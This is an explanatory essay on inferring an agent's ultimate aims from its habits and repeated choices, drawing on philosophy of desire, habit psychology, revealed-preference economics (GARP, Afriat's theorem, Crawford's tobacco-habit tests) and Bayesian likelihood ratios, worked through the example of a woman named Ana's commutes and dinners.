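# Inferring an agent's ultimate aim from its behaviour: what habits and repeated choices show

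## What is the argument from habit?

The argument from habit uses what an agent does repeatedly to infer what that agent wants, or doesn't want, for its own sake. Suppose Ana says that novelty is her ultimate aim, meaning that she wants it for itself and not for anything it brings her. Four routes of similar length and scenery lead from her flat to her office, and she takes the same one every working day. Each evening she eats one of the same few dinners. A friend who has watched this for a year may argue from these habits that novelty can't really be her ultimate aim.

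People mostly make the argument from habit in passing, against each other or against somebody's theory, and it has no canonical statement. It applies to any agent, meaning anything we can usefully describe as choosing actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. Knowing their ultimate aim helps people plan, since someone who arranges her life around an aim she doesn't have will probably arrange it badly. Habits are also a ready source of counterexamples to any theory that ascribes one ultimate aim to everybody. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that a model acting on its users' behalf may have preferences that clash with theirs, which is a practical reason to ask what an AI system aims at.

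### The argument in steps

Call the aim that an agent professes, or that a theory ascribes to it before anyone has looked at its behaviour, the stated aim. The argument then runs:

1. An agent with this ultimate aim would usually act on it when doing so is cheap.
2. This agent has had many cheap chances to act on it and has passed them up.
3. So the aim is probably absent, weaker than stated, or one of several.

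The argument needs the words "usually" and "probably" because it is not a proof. The probability of its conclusion depends on how often a real novelty-seeker would behave just as Ana does.

Step 1 relies on a view about what wanting is. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) reports that theories of this kind are the most widely held. In the more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Someone can have this disposition without acting on it. In the entry's example, Janet craves a yellow mango but isn't trying to get one, because there are none in the house and she can't face going to the shop. Step 1 includes the word "cheap" because of cases like this. The trip to the shop is an obvious explanation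 for Janet's inaction, whereas Ana is walking to work anyway.

The argument is weaker on some other theories of desire. If wanting novelty means being disposed to enjoy it, Ana might want it without ever arranging a detour herself, because she enjoys it whenever roadworks force her onto an unfamiliar street. Her friend would then miss this desire by looking for it in the routes she chooses.

Step 2 requires that Ana know about the other routes and that they really be open to her. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, retells an anecdote about an economist whose friend admires a sports car in a showroom and says he'd like one. "No you wouldn't", the economist answers, because otherwise he would have bought it. The friend meant that he'd like the car if he had the money. Ana's dinners are likewise weaker evidence than her route, because trying a new dish requires shopping,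 some skill and the risk of a bad meal, whereas trying a new street takes almost no effort or risk.

She also has to take *some* route, so her taking this one on a given Monday may show only that she doesn't care which. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on language models: when a test forces a choice between two options, strong preference, indifference and uncertainty all produce the same answer. The friend can partly answer this objection, because the evidence comes from the repetition and hardly at all from which street she chose. An agent who wanted novelty might be indifferent among the four routes on the first day, but by the tenth she should prefer the streets she hasn't walked to the one she has walked nine times.

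The argument doesn't apply to many of Ana's aims. She wants a good night's sleep before a trip, for example, because a tired traveller notices very little. If novelty is what she is after, sleep is an instrumental aim, something she wants only because it serves another aim. Walking down an unfamiliar street, however, is a small piece of novelty rather than a means to it. Philosophers call the desire for such a thing a realizer desire. Ana can't easily plead that she never saw the connection between new streets and her aim. She could still say that the old route is instrumental, perhaps because it leaves her mind free for new ideas at the office, and if that's true, the routine and the aim are compatible.

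### Not the only aim, not the strongest, or no aim at all

The friend's conclusion in step 3 could mean that novelty isn't Ana's *only* ultimate aim, that it isn't her *strongest*, or that it isn't an ultimate aim of hers *at all*. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

Utility is a number given to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. It need not measure pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) explains, older economists derived preferences from quantities of pleasure, while their successors took the preferences as basic and built the numbers to fit. Suppose that Ana's utility for a route is *n* times its novelty plus *c* times its comfort, where *n* and *c* are the weights she puts on each. Leaving her usual street would gain her an amount *g* of novelty and lose her an amount *l* of comfort. Ignoring ties, she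 stays on the usual street exactly when

*n* × *g* < *c* × *l*.

If novelty is her only ultimate aim, comfort has no weight of its own, so *c* is zero. She then stays only if *n* × *g* is less than zero, which can't happen if the other street offers any novelty. A single clear refusal is therefore enough to refute the claim, however small the stakes, unless staying gives her more novelty later.

The claim that novelty is her strongest aim is much harder to refute. If *n* is 2, *c* is 1, *g* is 1 and *l* is 3, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3, so Ana stays on her old street even though a unit of novelty matters twice as much to her as a unit of comfort. Because the four routes are similar, switching would bring little discomfort but also little novelty. To show that novelty isn't Ana's strongest aim, the friend would want a case where she rejects a lot of novelty that comes with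 little discomfort, such as a free and easy trip to a country she has never seen.

The claim that Ana doesn't care about novelty at all means that *n* is zero. Zero fits her behaviour, but with the numbers above so does every value of *n* below 3. Her staying put sets an upper limit of *c* × *l* ÷ *g* on the weight of novelty. The friend can lower that limit by finding chances that require her to give up less comfort, but no number of ordinary mornings will lower it to zero. Ana may also have what philosophers call a standing desire, one that isn't active in her mind at the moment. For example, someone can want new skates for two or three months and think of them only now and then.

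Routine is therefore most easily used as evidence against the exclusive claim, that a person wants only one thing for its own sake. Ordinary speakers are also least likely to make that claim. Someone can want a thing for its own sake and also want it for other reasons, or want other things as well. When Ana says she lives for novelty, she probably doesn't mean that comfort doesn't matter to her at all. Some theories do make the exclusive claim, such as psychological hedonism, which holds that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake.

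"Weaker than stated" is also hard to pin down because the units in the sum above are arbitrary and people don't agree on what makes a desire strong. On the usual account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, one desire is stronger than another if the agent would act on it when all else is equal, a separate action would satisfy each, and she believes she can't have both. Ana's choice of street comes close to meeting those conditions, which is much of the example's appeal. But the same entry points out that a person's readiness to act for a child's welfare varies with mood and sleepiness, though it would be odd to say that she cares less about the child when she is tired. Ana picks her route early in the morning, when she may be sleepy. Burdman (2025) argues that desires have several dimensions of strength, none of them privileged, including how long a desire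 persists and how often it comes back. If Ana's taste for novelty seizes her every spring and has gone by May, it is hard to say whether a year of identical commutes shows it to be weak.

### Reward functions, policies and habits

Machine learning researchers usually represent a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. For the aim Ana professes, a reasonable first attempt would be to give one point each time she walks a street she hasn't walked in the past month. A policy is the full rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. Ana's policy might include turning left at the front door on working days, taking the canal path if the road is closed, and ordering the dish she can't pronounce when she is abroad. Her friend has seen only the left turns. The rest of the policy covers situations that seldom or never come up, and it could be much more adventurous.

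Habit is the most troublesome of these terms. In everyday speech it can mean anything a person does regularly, but psychologists usually mean something narrower. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes habits as well-practised behaviours that cues set off automatically, without the goal "in mind". In the classical account, an agent first learns that a response gets it some outcome, then repeats the response in the same setting until the setting alone triggers it. Ana may have chosen her street in her first week because it was new to her. Now leaving by the front door is enough to make her turn left, so her routine could be left over from a search for novelty, even though it looks like evidence against that aim.

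Habit may account for a third to a half of human behaviour, according to estimates cited in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*. But frequent behaviour is not necessarily habitual, as *Creatures of habit*, an article on changing what clinicians do, warns. A better test is whether the agent would accept a substitute that has the same effect. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives the example of Tom, who drinks a beer after work. If Tom drinks it to get drunk, any other drink with the same effect should suit him, whereas a habitual drinker's behaviour follows the time and place more closely than the effect.

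Researchers disagree about whether habits also serve goals. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, objects that defining habits as stimulus-driven implies that no representation of a goal helps cause them, which makes it hard to establish whether any given behaviour is a habit. The argument from habit doesn't need this definition, since it starts only from repetition. But it works best if Ana chooses what she does each morning, because the more automatic her behaviour is, the less it shows about what she wants now.

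### Why people trust deeds over words

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what an agent chose when it could have chosen otherwise. Economists have turned this idea into a formal theory. Ana's behaviour suggests that she ranks her usual street above the other three. Her revealed aim would be the aim that best explains this ranking. Comfort is the natural candidate, but inferring an aim from the ranking takes a further guess.

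Stafford illustrates the contrast with a man who says he loves classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Most people will trust the listening record over what he says. He gives up nothing by claiming to love classical music, and the claim makes him look cultivated. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models, says more generally that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences emerge under constraints and trade-offs. Ana likewise gives up nothing by calling herself a lover of novelty, and the description flatters her.

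Some of this trust may come from observers' own assumptions. In *Theory of mind on demand*, a 2026 study of how people reason about other minds, participants tended to assume that others seek out what they prefer and that their actions reflect their values. One participant explained a mother's recycling and water-saving by her wish to help the planet. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests, on evidence it describes as circumstantial, that people attribute behaviour to habit less often than they should and see deliberate intention instead. If so, Ana's friend is inclined to treat a left turn that Ana hardly noticed making as evidence of what she thinks about novelty.

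A consistent pattern of choices may have little to do with what the chooser cares about. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in a pile and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that he prefers A to B, but the chooser never reads the files and always takes the one on top.

What people say about themselves is also evidence. A research summary from MIT Sloan describes a comparison of two ways of measuring consumer behaviour, by what people report and by what they do. The two largely gave the same results, with the caveat that economists shouldn't take a reported dollar amount literally. It seems sensible to treat Ana's words similarly. Her saying that she likes new things is decent evidence that she does, but the word "ultimate" calls for more caution, because it is a claim about how much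 novelty matters to her, which she has probably never had to check.

### The rival reading: a failure of self-control

Ana may reply that she does want novelty most and knows each morning that a different street would be better, but turns left anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will. The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* presents it as two claims that can't both be true. The first is that a person who judges A better than B, and believes she is free to do A, will try A if she tries either. The second is that people in this position sometimes try B. Step 1 of the argument from habit is in effect a hedged version of the first claim.

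Plato's Socrates denied that weakness of will is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Weakness of Will*, he held that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. If Socrates was right, Ana's left turn shows that she doesn't, at that moment, believe another street would be better. The economic essay *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It treats desire as part of the concept of action and deduces particular desires only from what people actually do. This protects the inference from action to desire, but it also means that Ana can't fail to act on her strongest desire, because whatever she did is what she most wanted, and much ordinary regret becomes hard to describe.

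Most people will think that such failures happen. *The Addict in Us all* identifies one source of them: after someone has settled on the right goal, she still has to carry it out, and habits can steer her behaviour at that stage whatever goal she has chosen. This explanation fits Ana's case better than temptation does, because it is hard to see what she would be giving in to by taking a familiar street. If she is failing, it is more likely because she never compares the routes.

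If Ana has the aim but is failing to act on it in this way, she ought to be annoyed when her friend points out the pattern and glad to follow if the friend leads her down another street, whereas she would be indifferent if she lacked the aim. Bouton reports that a change of context can restore goal-directed control of behaviour that had become habitual, so the friend would probably learn more from Ana's first weeks in a new city than from another year of the same left turn.

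## How do economists infer preferences from choices?

Economists infer what people prefer from what they buy as prices and budgets change. Older theories of demand started with utility, which nobody can observe, and worked out purchases from it. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead, because he wanted a theory of consumers "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". He reasoned that if someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the basket she bought. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, economists had previously judged choices by whether they served an underlying preference, but in the new theory the preference is only a formal representation of the choices, and motives play no part.

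Economists can use prices to see how much a buyer will give up for something. When the price of a dinner doubles, a buyer who still orders it gives up twice as much of what the money could otherwise buy. Ana's friend has no such evidence. Ana's four routes are about equally convenient every morning, so her choice never shows what she would give up to keep her usual street.

### Two weeks of dinners

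Suppose Ana has $6 to spend on dinners each week and always spends all of it. In week 1, a familiar dinner costs $1 and a novel one costs $2. In week 2, the prices swap. She buys three novel dinners in week 1 and three familiar ones in week 2.

No single ranking of the dinners explains both purchases. In week 1 she could have bought three familiar dinners for 3, with 3 left over, so she apparently ranks three novel dinners above three familiar ones. In week 2 she could have bought the three novel dinners for 3, but she bought the familiar ones. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which states that someone who buys basket A when she could afford a different basket B never buys B when she could afford A.

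The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time. On three shopping trips, someone could choose A over B, B over C and C over A without breaking it, although no ranking of the three baskets fits those choices. The generalised axiom (GARP) covers such chains. In their survey *Empirical Revealed Preference*, Crawford and De Rock (2013) say that a buyer reveals a preference for A over B if a chain of purchases leads from A to B and she could have afforded each basket when she bought the one before it. GARP then requires that when she bought B, it cost no more than A. It also allows ties, so someone may buy different baskets on the same budget if she likes them equally.

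Now suppose that Ana buys six familiar dinners in week 1 and three in week 2. In week 1 she could have afforded three, so her choice reveals that she prefers six to three. In week 2 six would have cost 12, which she couldn't afford, so buying three isn't evidence that she prefers three to six. Her purchases satisfy both axioms. But in week 2 she could also have bought six novel dinners instead of three familiar ones.

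### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that connects this kind of consistency with utility. In the theorem's modern form, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them, meaning that each basket scores at least as high as anything else the buyer could have afforded at the time. The function must always allow her to do better by consuming more of something. Without that condition, a function that gave every basket the same score would explain any purchases.

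Both statements are also equivalent to a third, which is easier to check by computer. For every pair of weeks *s* and *t*, there must be numbers that satisfy

*U*ₜ − *U*ₛ ≤ *λ*ₛ × (*p*ₛ*q*ₜ − *p*ₛ*q*ₛ).

Here *q*ₜ is the basket she bought in week *t*, and *p*ₛ is the list of prices in week *s*. The cost of week *t*'s basket at week *s*'s prices is *p*ₛ*q*ₜ, found by multiplying each price by the matching quantity and adding the results. *U*ₜ is the utility of week *t*'s basket, and *λ*ₛ, which must be positive, is the utility of one more unit of money in week *s*. So if week *t*'s basket has more utility than the one she bought in week *s*, the difference can be no greater than the utility of the extra money it would have cost her in week *s*.

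For the inconsistent fortnight, the bracket is 3 − 6 = −3 whichever week comes first. The inequalities are therefore *U*₁ − *U*₂ ≤ −3*λ*₂ and *U*₂ − *U*₁ ≤ −3*λ*₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible because both *λ*s are positive.

For the fortnight of familiar dinners, the inequalities are *U*₂ − *U*₁ ≤ −3*λ*₁ and *U*₁ − *U*₂ ≤ 6*λ*₂. The values *U*₁ = 6, *U*₂ = 3, *λ*₁ = 1 and *λ*₂ = ½ satisfy both. Here *U* counts familiar dinners, and *λ* is the number of them that a unit of money buys, which is one in week 1 and half of one in week 2. But a function that gives three points for a familiar dinner and one for a novel dinner explains the same purchases, so, as with her commute, the weight she puts on novelty need not be zero.

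### Why giving something up is better evidence than repetition

Suppose that all familiar dinners are worth the same to Ana, and that all novel dinners are worth the same as each other. At week 1 prices, she would buy only familiar dinners if a novel dinner were worth less than two familiar ones to her. Even if she valued a novel dinner 1.9 times as much as a familiar one, she would order the familiar dish every time, for years if prices didn't change, and her friend would think she was a creature of habit. Her order in week 2 shows much more about her preferences, because she now turns down two novel dinners for each familiar one. Under the same assumption, this means a novel dinner is worth at most half as much to her as a familiar one.

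The difference also affects what an economist can predict. Suppose both dinners cost 1.50 in week 3, so Ana can buy four. If the economist has seen only weeks like week 1, no matter how many, any mixture is consistent with GARP, including four novel dinners. If he has also seen week 2, she must buy at least three familiar dinners to remain consistent. Any four dinners with two or fewer familiar ones would have cost her 6 or less in week 2, when she chose three familiar dinners instead. Buying such a mixture in week 3, when three familiar dinners cost only 4.50, would contradict that choice.

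Ana's purchase in week 2 is also a clear refusal of the kind that would rule out novelty as her only ultimate aim. It is less decisive if she wants only three dinners a week, because she would have thrown away half of the novel dinners. In that case, she gave up only three novel dinners for three of the other kind, at the same total cost. The theory assumes that more is better, and an observer has to check whether that is true in each case.

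Ana's commute is a poor test by comparison. If the four routes take the same time every day, any switching between them counts as a tie under GARP, so she would pass whether she took one street all year or a different one each morning. Her friend would learn more on a day when roadworks add ten minutes to her usual street and she takes it anyway.

### Near misses, and tests that almost anybody passes

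Real buyers make small mistakes, and a single one can violate the axiom. In 1973 Afriat proposed measuring how bad a violation is by the money the buyer appears to waste. If she pays 6 for one basket when another that she has shown she prefers costs less, the difference is waste. The efficiency index is based on the smallest share of the budget that an economist must treat as wasted to make her choices consistent. In the inconsistent fortnight, Ana could have bought the other week's basket for 3 in both weeks, so the economist must treat half her budget as wasted. Had one of the two cheaper baskets cost 5.70 rather than 3, treating about 5% as wasted would have been enough to remove the contradiction, and most people would put that down to carelessness.

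Crawford and De Rock also describe a newer measure by Echenique and colleagues, the amount of money a trader could extract from an inconsistent buyer by repeatedly buying her baskets and selling them back to her. The trader could get 3 from Ana in each week, half of what she spent.

When a buyer passes, the test may have been too easy. In 1987 Bronars proposed measuring how often someone who chose at random would fail it. If Ana buys whole dinners and spends all her money, she has four possible baskets each week, and so 16 possible combinations over a fortnight. Only three of these violate GARP. If she chose at random, she would pass 81% of the time, so an economist learns very little from a pass. The 13 combinations that pass include the one in which she buys only novel dinners and the one in which she buys only familiar ones, because GARP tests whether her choices are consistent, not which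 kind of dinner she prefers.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that when buyers pass, it is hard to tell whether economic theory has succeeded or almost any behaviour would have passed. The measure they use, which the economist Reinhard Selten justified from axioms in 1991, is the share of buyers who pass minus the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. A model that everybody passes scores zero if no behaviour could have failed it. Ana's consistent fortnight scores 1 − 13/16, or about 0.19. Beatty and Crawford report that applying the measure to a panel of real consumers can lead economists to radically reassess how well their theory is doing.

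### How habit enters the theory

So far we have assumed that Ana's dinners last week don't affect what she wants this week. Samuelson himself doubted this, writing in 1952 that he would expect the wine he drank yesterday to affect how he traded off wine against milk today.

In their 1977 article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no arguing about tastes"), George Stigler and Gary Becker made the best-known attempt to explain habit without giving up stable tastes. They argued that economists should treat tastes as fixed and look for other reasons why behaviour changes or persists. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of the next concert because she has built up an ability to appreciate it. Making a new decision also takes time and information, so keeping to a habit can be the efficient response to a small or temporary change in circumstances.

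Becker and Kevin Murphy extended the approach to addiction in 1988. Their rational addict knows that smoking today will harm her and make her want to smoke more tomorrow, and she plans her consumption over time accordingly. The theory implies that smokers should cut down as soon as a government announces a future tax rise, and Gruber and Kőszegi found in 2001 that they do. The evidence for the theory is weaker than this suggests, because the standard statistical test tends to indicate addiction where there is none when researchers use aggregate data. Auld and Grootendorst showed this in 2004, using milk as their example.

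Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2010, found a way to test such models without assuming any particular utility function. In his basic version, the value of this quarter's tobacco depends on how much the household smoked last quarter. A forward-looking smoker then gets two things for the price of a packet: the smoking itself, and the effect of having smoked on her next quarter. In today's money,

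price = value of smoking now + value next quarter of having smoked.

For tobacco, Crawford requires the last term to be zero or negative, so smoking now must be worth at least its price. Economists see only the price, so Crawford's method searches for a way to split every price into these two parts, and for a rate at which the household discounts the future, that together make all the household's purchases consistent. The household fails the test if no such split and rate exist.

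He applied the test to a Spanish survey that followed households for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. He used couples in which the husband worked full-time and the wife was outside the labour force, and 2,388 of these households bought tobacco. He tested each household separately, so tastes could differ entirely between households. For comparison he ran GARP, which doesn't account for any link between quarters, and a life-cycle model, in which the household plans its spending over its whole life but past consumption doesn't affect present tastes. The last column below gives Selten's measure, which is the share of households that pass minus the share of random behaviour that passes.

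| Model | Households that pass | Random behaviour that fails | Selten's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP, no link between quarters | 97.2% | 3.9% | 0.011 |
| Life-cycle plan, no habits | 4.6% | 96.9% | 0.015 |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 75.4% | −0.002 |
| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 20.2% | 0.115 |
| Habits in all goods, lasting one quarter | 98.5% | 9.1% | 0.076 |

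Allowing for a one-quarter habit raises the pass rate from under 5% to about 25%, but random behaviour would pass that test just as often, so the increase isn't good evidence for habit. The two-quarter habit does better than chance, though by a fairly small margin. Crawford concludes that habit models can explain household behaviour reasonably well, which seems a little generous given these scores. In his favour, many of the households that failed the one-quarter test came close to passing. For half of them, changing the assumed interest rate by no more than about half a percentage point made their purchases fit.

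Among the households that passed the one-quarter test, the lasting effect of past smoking was typically about as important as the smoking itself. In *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013), Demuynck and Verriest added all past smoking to a single stock of habit. Their model had better predictive success on Spanish cigarette purchases than either the short-memory or the life-cycle model.

If past consumption matters in this way, repeated choices are partly evidence of a taste that the repetition itself produced. Ana may have picked her dinners almost at random in her first month and come to prefer them because she kept eating them. Her purchases could also look smooth because of how they were measured. Crawford warns that adding up spending over a quarter can produce a pattern much like habit when the household actually decides week by week.

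### Beliefs, and options nobody noticed

Many philosophers, and some economists, think we can infer preferences from choices only if we already know a good deal about the chooser's mind. Sen (1973) illustrates this in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who keep quiet because they follow a moral code behave exactly as if each cared about the other's sentence, though each may care only about his own.

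Sen later extended the criticism to consistency itself. His best-known example is a guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two but takes nothing when only one is left, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. Someone who didn't know her reason might think she prefers an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Ana's objective might similarly explain her inconsistent fortnight. Perhaps she wanted a change after a week of novel dinners, and her old meals were the most novel option in week 2.

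Beliefs also make it hard to infer preferences from choices. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives an example. After six heads in a row, a man asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, he asks for the reverse. If he thinks the other side of the coin is "due", he is attaching blueberries to the result he considers more likely, so he must like them better. If he just enjoys betting on a change in the coin, his choices show nothing about which berries he prefers. Kőszegi and Rabin offer the example in support of the revealed-preference method, because an economist who identifies the mistaken belief can then infer the preference, but it also shows that the economist has to identify the belief first.

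Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had turned a legitimate concern, that economics should be testable, into a mistaken demand that economists never mention subjective states. In his view, restated in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), a preference is a person's overall comparison of her options, and choices are evidence of it. Beck (2024), who opposes the theory's recent revival, describes another common objection in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. If a preference is only a pattern in Ana's choices, it can't cause them, and "she took that street because she prefers it" explains nothing.

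Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the economists but accepts that they must describe a person's options in a way that fits what the person believes about them. If Ana thinks the canal path is closed, taking it isn't one of her options. Once the options are described this way, Thoma argues, "preference" can still simply mean choice, and an economist doesn't have to say anything about what the chooser desires. This is useful because people choose from deliberation, impulse, duty and habit, and a theory that leaves the mental causes open can cover all of these. Researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons.

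Thoma also doubts that people have the detailed mental preferences that Hausman's side ascribes to them. In decision theory, the object of a preference might be drinking coffee on a morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Few people have an attitude to anything so specific. They want coffee, and an observer infers this broader desire from many specific choices.

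That account seems to suit the argument from habit better, because it treats inferring a ranking from choices and inferring an aim from that ranking as separate steps. But the concession about beliefs matters more here than for groceries, because a shopper can usually see what is on the shelf, whereas Ana may not have thought of the other three streets for months. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, points out that a revealed preference takes the options as given, although people partly create their options by deciding what to look for. Someone who makes a witty remark at dinner has already decided to spend her attention on finding witty things to say, and Edelman thinks the earlier decision reveals more about her. By the same reasoning, whether Ana ever looks at a map would show more about her interest in novelty than which street she takes.

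### A ranking without a reason

Even when the theory succeeds, it produces only a ranking of baskets, whereas ultimate aims are usually about characteristics that options have, such as novelty or comfort. Some economic models assume that consumers care about characteristics rather than goods, but as Crawford and De Rock explain, nobody pays separately for a characteristic. The economist has to divide the price of each good into what the buyer pays for each of its characteristics, which requires first deciding which characteristics matter. Crawford and De Rock also report Varian's 1988 result that if the prices or the quantities of even one good are missing entirely, no purchases can violate GARP, because some set of missing values will always make them consistent. Ana's friend has much the same problem, because he sees her route but not how much comfort or thinking time it gives her.

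Better data don't always help economists infer preferences. In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) proved that, without further assumptions about tastes, no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish consumers whose present enjoyment depends on what they consumed before from those whose present enjoyment depends on what they expect to consume later. For example, two people may have identical receipts for the same dinner, even though one chose it because of what they ate last week and the other because of what they expect to eat next week.

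Ana's order in week 2 is about as informative as a single purchase can be. It shows that she ranked three familiar dinners above six unfamiliar ones at those prices, but not why. She may find familiar food comforting, or she may be afraid of wasting money on something she won't like. She may also be cooking for a nephew who refuses to eat anything new.

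## How strongly does a repeated choice count against a stated aim?

A repeated choice counts against a stated aim when some other aim would have made that choice more probable. Ana's friend can put a number on this. He works out how probable her usual street is if she wants novelty, and how probable it is if she wants something else, such as a short trip. The likelihood ratio is the probability under the rival aim divided by the probability under novelty. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, then gives his new odds:

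odds on the rival afterwards = odds on the rival before × likelihood ratio.

### One morning

The friend needs a way of getting from an aim to the probability of a choice. People don't always choose what they value most, so researchers often use the softmax rule. It makes the probability of an option proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of β times the option's utility:

P(option) = *e*^(β × its utility) ÷ the sum of *e*^(β × utility) over all the options.

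The number β measures how reliably the agent picks what it values more. At β = 0, every option is equally probable. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always taking the best option. When one option's utility is 1 higher than another's, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to pick it at β = 1, and 7.4 times as likely at β = 2. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the utilities, so the units are a matter of convention here too.

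Suppose β is 1. If Ana wants novelty, and each of the three routes she hasn't tried is worth 1 to her and the familiar one 0, she takes the familiar route with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 3*e*), or 0.109. If she wants a short trip, and the familiar route is worth 1 more to her than each of the others, the probability is *e* ÷ (*e* + 3), or 0.475. Taking the familiar route once therefore favours the short-trip aim over novelty by a likelihood ratio of 4.35.

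Suppose the friend was 80% confident that Ana wants novelty and gave the other 20% to the short trip. His odds were 4 to 1 in favour of novelty. Dividing by 4.35 brings them to 0.92 to 1, so he is now about 48% confident. That is a big change of mind over one left turn. It is this big partly because he has considered only two aims, and partly because he has assumed that Ana chooses fairly carefully, as other values of β show:

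| β | Familiar route, if she wants novelty | Familiar route, if she wants a short trip | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.355 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.475 | 4.35 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.711 | 16.5 |

### Ten mornings

If Ana decides afresh every day, the daily ratios multiply. Over ten mornings the combined ratio is 4.35 to the power of ten, or about 2.4 million, and the probability that her aim is novelty falls to roughly 1 in 600,000. But if she decided on day 1 and copied that decision on days 2 to 10, the ratio stays at 4.35. The first morning's choice then determines the other nine whichever aim she has, so the friend learns nothing more about her aim by watching them.

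He probably doesn't know which of these is true. Suppose he allows a 10% chance that she is copying, whatever her aim. Ten identical mornings then have a probability of about 0.011 if she wants novelty (0.9 × 0.109¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.109) and about 0.048 if she wants a short trip (0.9 × 0.475¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.475). This reduces the ratio from 2.4 million to 4.4, almost exactly what it was after one day. Even a 1% chance of copying would reduce it to 4.9.

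This happens because an unbroken run is strong evidence of copying. A copier takes the familiar route every time, whereas someone who wanted a short trip and decided afresh at β = 1 would take it less than half the time, and would take it ten times running in only about 6 cases in 10,000. A higher β makes unbroken runs less surprising in someone who decides afresh. But whatever β the friend assumes, and however many mornings he watches, the mornings after the first can multiply the first morning's ratio by at most 1 divided by the chance of copying, which is a factor of ten if that chance is 10%.

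I think this is the most important fact about the argument from habit, because people usually cite how long the habit has lasted as the main evidence.

 

The friend could object that someone who loves novelty is less likely to start copying her past choices. If she is half as likely to, the ratio doubles to about 8.8, which supports his case but is still far below millions. Experiments are needed to find out how often real habits copy past choices.

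### What makes the ratio large

The argument assumes that Ana knows about the alternatives and could take them with little downside, and the ratio shows how much each condition matters. Suppose that any untried route would make Ana late, and that lateness lowers a route's value to her by 1 even if she wants novelty, perhaps because she needs her job to pay for her travels. All four routes then have the same value to her, so she takes the familiar one with probability 0.25. The ratio falls to 1.9 a day, and ten independent days would give about 620 instead of 2.4 million. A novelty-seeker might also have other reasons for repeating herself.

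If the other three streets never cross her mind, she takes the usual one with probability 1 under either aim, and the ratio is 1. If the friend thinks there is an even chance of this, one morning gives him a ratio of only 1.3. The ratio also depends on the number of options. It would be 2.7 with one alternative street instead of three, and 6.0 with ten. Ana's friend has to work out the options himself, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that the set of options an observer has in mind can strongly shape the inference, and that standard tests of goal inference usually avoid this problem because the experimenter supplies the options.

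Finally, the friend needs a rival aim that predicts the behaviour well. If his only alternative is that Ana picks streets at random, her usual street has a probability of 0.25 under that alternative, and the ratio is 2.3. A probability can't exceed 1, so at β = 1 the ratio from a single morning can't exceed 9.2. The friend can't calculate a ratio if he says only that Ana's aim isn't novelty, without proposing an alternative.

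### What it costs to rescue the aim

Ana can defend her stated aim by adding an assumption, such as that she loves novelty but unfamiliar streets make her anxious before work. This could well be true, but it can't be more probable than the claim that she loves novelty, because it includes that claim and adds another.

Suppose the friend thinks that one novelty-lover in ten has this anxiety, and that it makes her as likely to take the usual street as someone who wants a short trip. Allowing for the anxiety lowers one morning's ratio only from 4.35 to 3.3, but it lowers the ratio for ten independent mornings from 2.4 million to about 10. The second ratio is about 10 because the friend thought only one novelty-lover in ten had the anxiety. Over those ten mornings, the friend's confidence that Ana wants novelty falls from 80% to about 29%, and almost all of that 29% is confidence that she both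 wants novelty and has the anxiety.

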